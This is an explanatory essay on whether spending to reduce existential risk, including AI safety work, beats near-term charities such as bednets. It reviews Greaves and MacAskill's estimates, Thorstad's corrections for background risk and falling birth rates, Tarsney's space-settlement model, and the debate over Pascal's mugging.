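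Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the second input, the share of the risk that $1 billion would remove, is 1%. This is their own estimate, since the surveys do not cover the question. It also reflects how little was being spent at the time. They wrote in 2021 that the only major foundation with a focus on AI safety and policy was spending under $30 million a year on them, so $1 billion would have paid for more than three decades of its grants. They regard this neglect as crucial to their argument, and say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects.

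Greaves and MacAskill give a set of inputs on which the case for AI safety fails. If N is 10^14, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then each $100 saves only 0.001 lives in expectation, a twenty-fifth as many as bednets. All three assumptions have to be that pessimistic. If $1 billion removed 1% of the risk instead, AI safety would save 40 times as many lives as bednets, and if only N were changed, to 10^18, it would save 400 times as many. Greaves and MacAskill consider the full combination unreasonable, but they accept that others may disagree.

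A more damaging possibility is that the spending might do as much harm as good. If the expected reduction in risk is zero or negative, multiplying it by a larger N cannot make the project worthwhile. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also point out that society could first pay for research into which projects work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. To reject their case as impractical, a critic would have to show that nothing available now has a worthwhile effect and that nothing better is likely to turn up. That would be hard to show, but the reply also makes their case depend even less on projects whose effects anyone has measured.

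### Asteroids and pandemics

The evidence is better for asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill looked first at the Spaceguard Survey, a NASA programme that had cost $71 million by 2012. By then it had tracked more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and all those at least 10 kilometres wide in 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that the survey had reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16 for every $100 spent.

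For future work, they started from a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century. They took two further assumptions from Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021): that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people reduce that danger by 5% by deflecting the asteroid or stocking shelters. Multiplying the three figures gives the reduction in extinction risk that $1.2 billion would buy, which is 1 in 300 billion. Each $100 achieves less than a thousandth as much as it did in the original survey, which had already found most of the large asteroids.

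For pandemics, they relied on Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the risk of extinction in three ways. One used the Oxford conference survey, in which the median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100.

The second method began with a published assessment of accidents in American laboratories that make dangerous viruses more transmissible or lethal. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied the annual chance of a global pandemic by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a fraction they called somewhat arbitrary.

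The third method extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended that pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people and assumed that a tenth of those attacks would lead to extinction. They made a similar calculation for wars.

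Greaves and MacAskill discarded the survey because of its flaws and averaged the estimates from the other two methods to get a risk of about 1 in 22,000 over the next century. They cite the same survey in support of their AI estimate, for which they had no equivalent of the other two methods. They then assumed that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would remove 1% of the pandemic risk, a reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million. The $250 billion is at the upper end of the expected cost, and the programme is broad rather than designed specifically to prevent extinction, so more targeted work might do better.

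The table gives their results in lives per $100, to compare with 0.025 for bednets.

| Spending | N = 10^24 | N = 10^18 | N = 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey (past) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger healthcare systems | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With N at 10^24 or 10^18, every project in the table beats bednets. With N at 10^14, healthcare systems fall slightly short, and the search for the remaining asteroids falls short by a factor of about 900. The Spaceguard Survey still beats bednets, but nobody can fund its past work again, so AI safety is the only future project in the table that does. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument works even on this restricted estimate, but there it depends on AI safety, the project for which they had the least evidence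 of what money can achieve. Someone who rejects their AI inputs would have to include space settlement or digital minds in the estimate, or find a better project, to reach the same conclusion.

### The break-even reduction

Another way to make the comparison is to ask how small a reduction in risk would still be worth buying. The break-even reduction is the smallest absolute risk reduction at which spending on existential risk matches the best known near-term charity. Greaves and MacAskill do not calculate it, but it follows from their benchmark by simple division. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion saves 250,000 people, so the threshold is

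break-even reduction per $1 billion = 250,000 ÷ N

The benchmark is still about right. GiveWell (2026), the charity evaluator from which the $4,000 figure came, estimates that the more than $1 billion it has directed to malaria prevention will save over 235,000 lives. Updating the figure would barely move the thresholds:

| N | Break-even reduction per $1 billion | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^-9 | 1 in 400 million |
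| 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^-19 | 1 in 4 billion billion |
| 10^52 | 2.5 × 10^-47 | 1 in 4 × 10^46 |

The first threshold is low, but spending on healthcare systems falls narrowly short of it, reducing risk by about 1.8 × 10^-9 per $1 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, AI safety spending easily exceeds the threshold, and would still do so if they had overestimated its benefit a thousandfold. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, $1 billion would only have to remove one part in 400,000 of that risk to match bednets.

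Practically any project with some tendency to make humanity safer would exceed the third threshold, a reduction in risk of 10^-47, which is too small for any study to detect. A donor who accepted N = 10^52 would therefore learn little by comparing a safety project with bednets, and would learn more by asking whether a project lowers the risk at all and which project lowers it most.

Bednets may also affect existential risk, but Greaves and MacAskill count only their near-term benefits. If $1 billion of bednets also made catastrophe less likely by 2.5 × 10^-9, perhaps by making poor countries more stable, the programme would be worth twice as much at N = 10^14. At N = 10^52, a reduction of 10^-40 would be worth a trillion lives, four million times the number the nets save directly. Greaves and MacAskill accept that bednets could turn out to be the best way of helping the far future, but think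 it unlikely. They argue that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the charity that does most for people now also did most for people a million years from now. This is a reason to doubt that bednets are the best long-term option, but it doesn't justify setting their long-term effects at zero.

### Illustrations and premises

Bostrom used a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10^-20) to show how much room for error the argument has, though critics often quote the figure as if he had recommended a project with that chance of success. In the same paper, he described estimates of 10–20% existential risk this century as typical. Greaves and MacAskill's example of one millionth of one percentage point is also an illustration. A critic who shows that 10^-20 is too small a probability to act on has not yet given a reason to reject a project that would lower the risk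 by one percentage point.

Other authors do rest their conclusions on small reductions in risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that preventing extinction from disease can be cost-effective even on their lowest estimates of the risk, in reply to sceptics who think it too unlikely to be worth spending money on. Greaves and MacAskill include asteroid detection among the projects that do more good per dollar than bednets, which likewise requires accepting that a 1 in 300 billion chance of saving humanity is worth $1.2 billion.

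*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* also uses small changes as premises. It compares AI safety with preparing for disasters that would disable industry, and estimates how much each year of earlier preparation would add to the long-term value of humanity. In one model the gain ranges from 0.00009% to 0.4%, with a mean of 0.07%. In the other the mean is 0.00017%, about 400 times smaller. Both models favour further preparation, but the gap between their results shows how much such an estimate can depend on who builds the model.

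The AI case could belong to either group, depending on who is spending the money. For a society with $1 billion to spend, Greaves and MacAskill assume a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000, which is small but within the range that governments regularly pay for. A donor who gives $10,000 contributes a hundred-thousandth of that sum and, if the effect is proportional, lowers the risk by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill think the effect is approximately proportional. Organisations that work on these risks accept gifts of any size, and if the best opportunities are funded first, early donations should achieve more per dollar than later ones. The same $10,000 would save two or three people from malaria. The case for giving it to AI safety instead depends on the donor accepting a one-in-ten-billion chance as reason enough.

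## How continuing risk and slow population growth shrink the numbers

Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill assume that if humanity survives the danger at hand, N future lives will follow. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, replies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that people who survive one danger will still face others, and may choose to have few children. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but disputes the size of N. He thinks that with a realistic N, reducing existential risk might be no better than ordinary charity.

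### Risk that adds up

Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, here a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole span considered. If the risk is r in every century, then over T centuries

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^T

An extinction risk that seems tolerable for one century makes extinction almost certain if it continues for enough centuries. At a 1% risk per century, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

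Bostrom's Earthbound estimate of 10^16 lives requires a billion people to live on Earth for ten million centuries. When he valued a 10^-8 cut in risk at 10^8 lives, he assumed that avoiding catastrophe would secure that whole period. Thorstad asks how low the risk per century must be for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting so long:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8

The solution is a risk per century of r ≈ 1.8 × 10^-6, or about two in a million. Thorstad's working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, which is a small error. Many advocates put the risk this century at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten million centuries, written as a decimal, would have more than 969,000 zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit.

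Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction is really an enormous one. This is only partly fair, because the project Bostrom was valuing does not itself have to make later centuries safe. If they will be safe anyway, someone who lowers this century's risk by 10^-8 does give humanity an extra 10^-8 chance of lasting the full billion years. Such low rates of extinction also have a precedent in nature, since the group of animals that includes the nautilus has lasted about 500 million years. But Bostrom's multiplication works only if someone eventually makes civilisation about 100,000 times safer than pessimists think it is now, and later generations keep it that way.

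Thorstad doubts that they would. Each generation would have to make sacrifices for safety that mostly benefits people born later, and no generation can punish its successors for being careless. In his example of a single lapse, the aim is an average risk of one in a million, but the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. About 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to that target.

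### Risk from everything else

A vaccine programme does nothing to prevent nuclear war. Background risk is the existential risk that remains from all the sources an action does not address, and it limits how much future the action can save. Suppose that v people live in each century and the total risk is r in every century. The expected number of future lives is then each century's population multiplied by the chance of surviving that long:

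N = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through one century, 64% for two and 51% for three, and the whole infinite series adds up to only four centuries' worth of people. Thorstad recalculated several published estimates in this way:

| Scenario | Original estimate | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
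| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

The bottom two rows still look astronomical only because Thorstad generously spread the population evenly over time, as if people had already filled the Solar System or the galaxy. If filling the Solar System instead takes 10,000 years, then at 20% risk per century the chance of surviving that long is about 2 × 10^-10, and the 4 × 10^19 lives shrink to about 8 billion.

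These numbers matter most near the break-even point. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, AI safety work lowers the risk by 10^-5 per $1 billion, so it does as much good as spending the same amount on bednets when N is 2.5 × 10^10. With ten billion people per century and a 20% risk per century, N is 4 × 10^10, and AI safety work does 1.6 times as much good as bednets, rather than 4,000 times as much. With Bostrom's one billion people per century, it does about a sixth as much.

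Thorstad developed the same model further in *High risk, low reward* (2023), where he drew a conclusion that surprises many people. Campaigners often stress how high existential risk is in order to show that reducing it is urgent. If the risk is the same in every century, however, a high level makes the work less valuable. Take a project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving the century is worth v/r lives in expectation, counting the people of this century, so the project is worth

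f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk cancels out, so the value of reducing it by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high it was. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing it altogether is worth one extra century of human life. If a project instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, its value is inversely proportional to the initial risk, so taking one point off a 1% risk is worth twenty times as much as taking one point off a 20% risk.

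An advocate could object that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one, and Thorstad considers that possibility too. If r is 20%, a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century of present-day life when the value of a century grows in proportion to time, 4.5 centuries when it grows with the square of time, and about 60 when it grows with the cube. If r is 0.02%, the three figures are 500 centuries, 5 million and 75 billion. Growth therefore strengthens the case greatly, but mainly for people who already think the world is quite safe.

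Even a project that lowers existential risk permanently adds little value if the risk is high. Cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth in every future century adds only five-ninths of the value of one century, because the remaining 18% risk still makes a catastrophe likely to happen fairly soon.

### What happens to the biosecurity estimates

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years, or 10^16 years of life in all, and that $250 billion would remove 1% of the biological risk. They divided the cost by the expected number of years of life it would save. Thorstad put background risk into their sum. If b is the biological part of the total risk r, and each century contains 10^12 years of life, a cut that lasts for ever adds

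10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)] years of life

A cut in risk that affects only the present century, which he thinks more realistic, adds 10^12 × 0.01b / r. The table gives the resulting cost in dollars per year of life. The first row uses the 2% median from the Oxford conference survey.

| Source of risk estimate | Original cost | Lasting cut, r = 20% | This century only, r = 20% | This century only, r = 1% |
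|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.13 | 50 | 250 | not possible (b exceeds r) |
| Laboratory accidents | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 60,000 to 3.1 million | 3,000 to 150,000 |
| War and terrorism | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 35,000 to 100,000 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Before his corrections, biosecurity met that standard on two of the three methods and on part of the third. With r at 20%, the corrected figures meet it only if the survey is right and the benefits last forever. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, and some of the corrected figures are still within that limit.

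Most of the loss in cost-effectiveness comes from setting r, the risk per century, at 20%. If r is 1%, a lasting cut in risk is as cost-effective as in the original estimates. The expected future is 10,000 years instead of a million, but the project lowers the risk in roughly a hundred centuries instead of one, so the two effects cancel. Thorstad also objects, whatever the value of r, that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk and the length of the future separately and then multiplied them, even though a high risk of catastrophe in every century would probably make the future short.

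### How many people will be born

Present birth rates give little reason to expect that the population will grow to fill the space available to it. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. In 2022 the figure was 1.8 in the United States, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline.

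The economists Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, calculate that 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born if the average settled at 1.66 children per woman. Even at 1.8, the figure is only about 30 billion. A rough calculation shows why it is so small. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 4 billion in a thirty-year generation. Replacing a generation takes slightly more than two children per woman, so at 1.66 each generation is about four-fifths the size of the last. The total number of future births is then 4 billion ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 billion, however long humanity survives. Chappell (2025), in *Debate Depopulation Matters*, writes that about 120 billion births have already happened and that on this path the all-time total would never reach 150 billion, which means about four-fifths of all births would be in the past.

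That would bring N to almost exactly the break-even point for AI safety, and far below it for the other projects that Greaves and MacAskill considered. It would also upset Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars, in which he supposed that the survivors of the first war would rebuild. If births shrink by a fixed fraction in each generation, a war that kills 99% of people also prevents about 99% of later births, and killing the last 1% adds very little to the loss. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that the answer is no, at least in standard population models. Thorstad draws on their work to suggest that an ordinary large war or famine might prevent between a hundredth and a tenth as many future lives as extinction would.

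Spears and Geruso worry that a small population would be easier to wipe out and could not sustain the complex economy on which a flourishing future depends. They do not conclude that the far future is unimportant. In the EA Forum post *How do longtermists respond to "With a Whimper"*, a reader points to two more consequences, that huge safety projects would be harder to afford and that technology would advance more slowly. If N is 20 to 30 billion because of low birth rates, persuading people to have more children could increase the total more than preventing catastrophe would. Spears and Geruso have since written a popular book, *After the Spike*, though Life & Letters (2025) notes that they do not propose a policy programme or demand large families.

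A projection of slow population growth over several centuries could be wrong if some groups, such as certain religious communities, keep having many children. A million people whose numbers doubled every thirty years would outnumber today's world population in under 400 years. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in the most fertile groups, that children only partly copy their parents' family size, and that habits have plenty of time to change over several centuries. These are good reasons to doubt that any particular group will keep growing, but weaker reasons to be sure that none will.

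Technology might also make children easier to have and to raise. Thorstad answers that fertility treatment, washing machines, disposable nappies and a near-halving of working hours in many countries have not stopped birth rates from falling. Chappell similarly quotes Spears and Geruso's *After the Spike*, which reports that none of the 26 countries where lifetime birth rates have fallen below 1.9 has ever gone back above replacement. That record is striking, but it covers only a few decades. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf complains that Spears and Geruso dismiss the possibility that future generations may want different things, and calls the result "sloppy futurism".

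In *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), Geruso claims only that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves. The expected number of future births can still depend on less likely futures. Someone who is 99% sure of 25 billion future births and gives a 1% chance to Greaves and MacAskill's 10^14 should expect about 10^12, which is forty times the break-even point for AI safety.

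The largest gap in the demographic case is digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out of his projections because their numbers might follow quite different rules. He admits that a digital population programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than people to use the available room. Anyone who counts such minds fully may then have to put their development and safety ahead of human welfare, an implication Thorstad leaves readers to judge.

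### Settling the stars under constant threat

Space settlement could overcome both problems, since each newly settled star adds people and the total grows faster than a modest risk reduces it. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney models how modest the risk has to be. He compares spending $1 million on vitamin supplements in poor countries, which gains 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to make humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years.

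To bias the comparison against the second option, Tarsney chose a very low estimate of its effect. He supposed that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, which is two trillionths of the labour available over those thousand years, so it raises the chance of survival by p = 2 × 10^-14.

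After the first thousand years, settlers move out in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The value of the project, in years of healthy life, is

value = p × ∫ [E + S × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt

E is the value of one year of life on Earth for about 6 billion people. S is the value of one year of life around each settled star, where Tarsney sets the population at 300 million. The settlers' speed is s, and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance they have covered by time t. That number grows with the cube of time because the settlers spread out in a sphere. The last factor, e^(−rt), is the chance that nothing has wiped out the project's effect by time t.

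Two kinds of event could end the project's effect. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the project saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and filled the same space, so our survival would no longer make a difference. Tarsney combines both kinds of event into one constant yearly rate, r.

Tarsney found that the project is more valuable than vitamins if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. Over much of the range, a tenfold fall in r makes the project 10,000 times as valuable. If people never leave the Solar System, r must be below about one in 800,000 per century, which Tarsney considers very demanding.

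Thorstad kept the model but assumed slower settlement. He thought colonists would have little reason to move on until their planet became crowded, and allowed a thousand years for that. With stars about five light-years apart, the frontier then advances at 0.5% of the speed of light, and the risk threshold falls to 0.145% per century. The settlers are twenty times slower and reach one eight-thousandth of the volume in a given time, yet the threshold drops only about ninefold. This is because the expected number of future lives rises with the cube of the speed but falls with the fourth power of the risk.

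Both thresholds are easier to meet than they look. The rate applies only from about the year 3000, so a reader who puts this century's risk at 20% may still expect the risk per century to be below 1% by then. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety works out at 10^-8 per $1 million, which is 500,000 times higher than Tarsney's value of p.

Tarsney's most important step was to admit that he did not know r, or whether anyone will settle space. He gave expansion a one in a thousand chance and, if it happens, a one in a thousand chance that r is no higher than one in a million a year. Together these have a probability of only one in a million, but that is enough to make the project worth at least 47 times as much as the vitamins. He then added a one in a million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running happy minds, and a one in a hundred chance that they travel at 80% of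 the speed of light, which made the project at least 160 billion times better.

Tarsney was uneasy about this result. On some plausible views, he wrote, nearly all the advantage comes from a chain of unlikely assumptions with a joint probability of perhaps 10^-18 or less, though on more hopeful views it might be 10^-8 or higher. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the probability of the computers, or of such fast travel, might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney thought this overconfident but conceded that the evidence could not settle the question.

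### The time of perils

The most direct way to defend a large estimate of future lives is to deny that existential risk will stay constant. On the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The idea goes back to Sagan, who imagined civilisations across the universe inventing the means to destroy themselves, then either learning to control those means or perishing.

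In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out how much this would help. Suppose that the perils last for n centuries with risk r in each, and that the safe period afterwards is worth V. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^n] + f × r × (1 − r)^(n−1) × V

The first term can never exceed one century of life. Any astronomical value has to come from the second, which multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the remaining perils and by the value of the safe future. With r at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth the following number of centuries:

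| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value of reducing risk today depends on both how soon the perils end and how low the risk then falls. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it on each day of a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left. But if the perils end after two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, each percentage point of risk removed today is worth about four-fifths of what Bostrom said.

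One reason to expect the risk to fall so far is that humanity may mature. Sagan hoped that it would become wiser, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts existential risk by 2100 at one in six, writes of humanity growing up and acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this reason weak. He points out that at least two countries already contain over 15% of the world's people. Even compared with a country that has 5%, a world government would have only twenty times as many citizens to protect. Unity alone should therefore make safety seem no more than about twenty times as important to whoever is in charge, and pessimists need the risk to fall by much more than that.

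A second argument, from economics, is that people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and have a lot to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In a model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020, this spending can drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he has two main objections. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and having enough goods does not slow technology down. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far because every country would prefer others to pay.

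Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate for total existential risk. An engineered virus could travel to Mars with the colonists, and a hostile machine that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to spare them. The distance between stars might eventually protect people from such threats, but not for many millennia.

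Thorstad deliberately left out the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other danger. He said the question was too large for one paper. His most detailed recent critic relies on this argument.

### A small credence in lasting safety

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2025), replied to Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that very advanced AI would all but remove the danger of extinction for billions of years. To be cautious, he supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we achieve it. Together these divide the value of preventing a catastrophe today by a hundred. Applied to Bostrom's smallest estimate,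 that leaves

1% × 10^16 = 10^14 lives

Uncertainty about the risk can imply a much longer expected future than a known, moderate risk does. Someone might be 99% sure that the risk will always be 20% per century and see a 1% chance that it will always be one in ten million. Averaging the two rates gives 19.8%, which implies a future of about four centuries. Averaging the lengths of the two futures gives about 100,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Expected value requires the second calculation. Thorstad's table of reduced estimates is correct for each value of r, but no row gives the expected N for someone who is unsure of r.

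An N of 10^14 is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. At that number, AI safety easily beats bednets, but strengthening healthcare systems to prevent pandemics does slightly worse than bednets. Thorstad's corrections can therefore change whether pandemic prevention beats bednets, even for someone who accepts Adelstein's reply. To change the result for AI safety in the same way, a critic would have to put the chance of reaching Bostrom's long, safe future below about one in 400,000.

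Even a perfectly safe world would contain only 20 to 30 billion more people if births dwindled away, so a large N also requires many births. Adelstein treats population in the same way as risk. If there is a 1% chance that people will try to fill the available space, N falls by another factor of a hundred. This brings the combined estimate to 10^12, which is still forty times the break-even point for AI safety but less than a hundredth of what the healthcare programme would need.

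Most of the dispute therefore depends on how likely civilisation is to become extremely safe soon and remain so. Thorstad's first two corrections both follow from assuming that it will not. His demographic correction does not need that assumption, but it extrapolates a few decades of evidence across centuries and does not account for digital minds. He gives good reasons to think lasting safety is unlikely, but they do not come close to showing that its probability is below one in 400,000, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could.

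One commenter critical of Adelstein points out that he has changed his argument. It began as the claim that dangerous technology threatens a vast future. It now requires a technology powerful enough to eliminate every other danger, people who use it well, and descendants who choose to multiply. This is harder to argue to a donor, particularly one who doesn't believe in superintelligent machines. Another commenter observes that in ordinary life, larger promised rewards are usually less likely to arrive, and sees no reason why astronomical ones should be an exception.

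In his post, Adelstein answers the second point by arguing that large futures stop mattering only if their probability falls at least as fast as their size increases, and that even a slight doubt about whether it does is enough to make them matter again. He goes well beyond Bostrom's figures. There is some chance, he says, that our descendants will find a way to create far more than 10^52 happy minds, so even 10^500 is an underestimate, and if there is any chance of infinitely many, the expected number is infinite. A commenter on his blog objected that every other action must then have the same chance of infinite value, so a donor can no longer use the calculation to decide what to do.

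## Why critics compared the argument to Pascal's mugging

Adelstein's commenter complained that a calculation with no upper limit cannot guide a donor. Critics have made similar complaints since at least 2010, usually by comparing the argument from future lives to Pascal's mugging.

The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue succeeds because Pascal assigns a fixed probability to the reward and cannot check it, so the mugger can raise his offer until it is big enough. Estimates of future lives have also risen, from Sagan's 5 × 10^14 in 1983 to Bostrom's 10^58 in 2014, and Adelstein considers even 10^500 too low. Unlike the mugger, all three gave reasons for their figures, but nobody alive today will be able to check them.

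When N is that large, almost any probability is enough to justify spending. Suppose a donor accepts N = 10^52 and believes that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by 10^-5. She then reads a critique of the field and cuts her estimate by a factor of a trillion, to 10^-17. AI safety needs a reduction of only 2.5 × 10^-47 to match bednets, so it still beats them by a factor of about 4 × 10^29. Facts about AI now barely affect her decision. The interests of people alive now barely affect it either, because saving a billion of them counts for no more than lowering the risk by 10^-43.

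Many people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities. Ozy Brennan, who wrote *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people working on AI safety how likely AI was to cause human extinction. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, never one in a sextillion (10^-21). Someone who puts the risk at 5% has to defend that number and then show that research or regulation would reduce it. If new evidence persuaded her that the risk was one in a billion, she would move to another cause. This responsiveness to evidence is an advantage, and her argument would lose it if she answered every doubt about the 5% by saying that, with so many future lives at stake, a risk of one in a quadrillion would be enough.

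### Karnofsky and the "non-contingent" argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was among the first to make the comparison in print. In August 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he discussed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a charity Yudkowsky had founded to work on AI risk. A reader asked how any charity for living people could match even a fairly small reduction in existential risk, if total utility is what counts. Karnofsky accepted the point but thought it fell far short of showing that donors should fund existential risk charities. He had discussed many proposals and was not convinced that any of them would improve humanity's chances by more than a negligible amount.

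He was also bothered that the arguments sounded "non-contingent", meaning they would have seemed equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out. He preferred projects likely to produce visible results fairly soon, because the people running them can then use those results to correct their mistakes.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that many worthwhile efforts give each participant only a tiny chance of making the difference. A vote in a swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet people don't regard voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. By the same reasoning, it could be sensible to pay for a 1 in 10 million chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point, an expected reduction of one in a billion. Beckstead thought that a lifetime of well-chosen donations might achieve a reduction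 of that size. Gregory Lewis goes further in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, arguing that if people should dismiss one-in-a-billion chances, then voting in any very large election is irrational.

Karnofsky answered that low probabilities did not trouble him. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He used "mugging" to mean a story with enormous stakes and no serious empirical support, to which he could not assign a probability low enough to justify refusing. The election comparison doesn't address this objection, because researchers can estimate the chance of a decisive vote from polls and past results.

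Beckstead suggested that a minimum probability would be enough, without an exact figure. He could not say how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, but he was confident that the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replied that he could not set even a minimum for the institute's chance of success. Someone may be sure that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and still be unable to set a minimum for the good that one charity will do, because the charity might make things worse. Another commenter, Ian Turner, had already asked what would happen if an organisation trying to reduce existential risk caused the end of life instead.

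Karnofsky also had a statistical reason for his caution. As *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* explains, he treated an estimate of a charity's effectiveness as a noisy measurement. If very few charities are extraordinarily effective and a rough estimate rates one that highly, the estimate is most likely wrong. Karnofsky agreed with the post's title, because he thought the adjustment defeated only a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong argument that it can make a difference.

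In a recorded conversation with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014), Holden Karnofsky called it "complete guesswork" how many people would live if humanity settled the stars. He wrote 3^^^3 on a whiteboard for the number, and when Yudkowsky protested, he joked that 10^50 was almost the same. Yudkowsky said it was the wrongest thing he had ever heard Karnofsky say. Yudkowsky had written in 2013 that numbers on the scale of the visible universe, around 10^80, were too small to cause the problem he had invented Pascal's mugging to illustrate. Karnofsky's concern applies to much smaller numbers, because it arises wherever people lack the mental precision to judge how small a probability is.

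Karnofsky then granted, for the sake of argument, that the future might hold 10^50 lives, but said this should change donors' priorities less than Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser supposed. He argued that any disaster on an unprecedented scale might halt the progress that would take humanity to the stars, so he saw little point in separating risks that could kill everyone from those that would "only" wreck civilisation. Yudkowsky objected that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects matters ninety times as much as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate the chances that well. The number of future lives cancels out of this comparison, so even people who agree on 10^50 need evidence about particular disasters to settle it.

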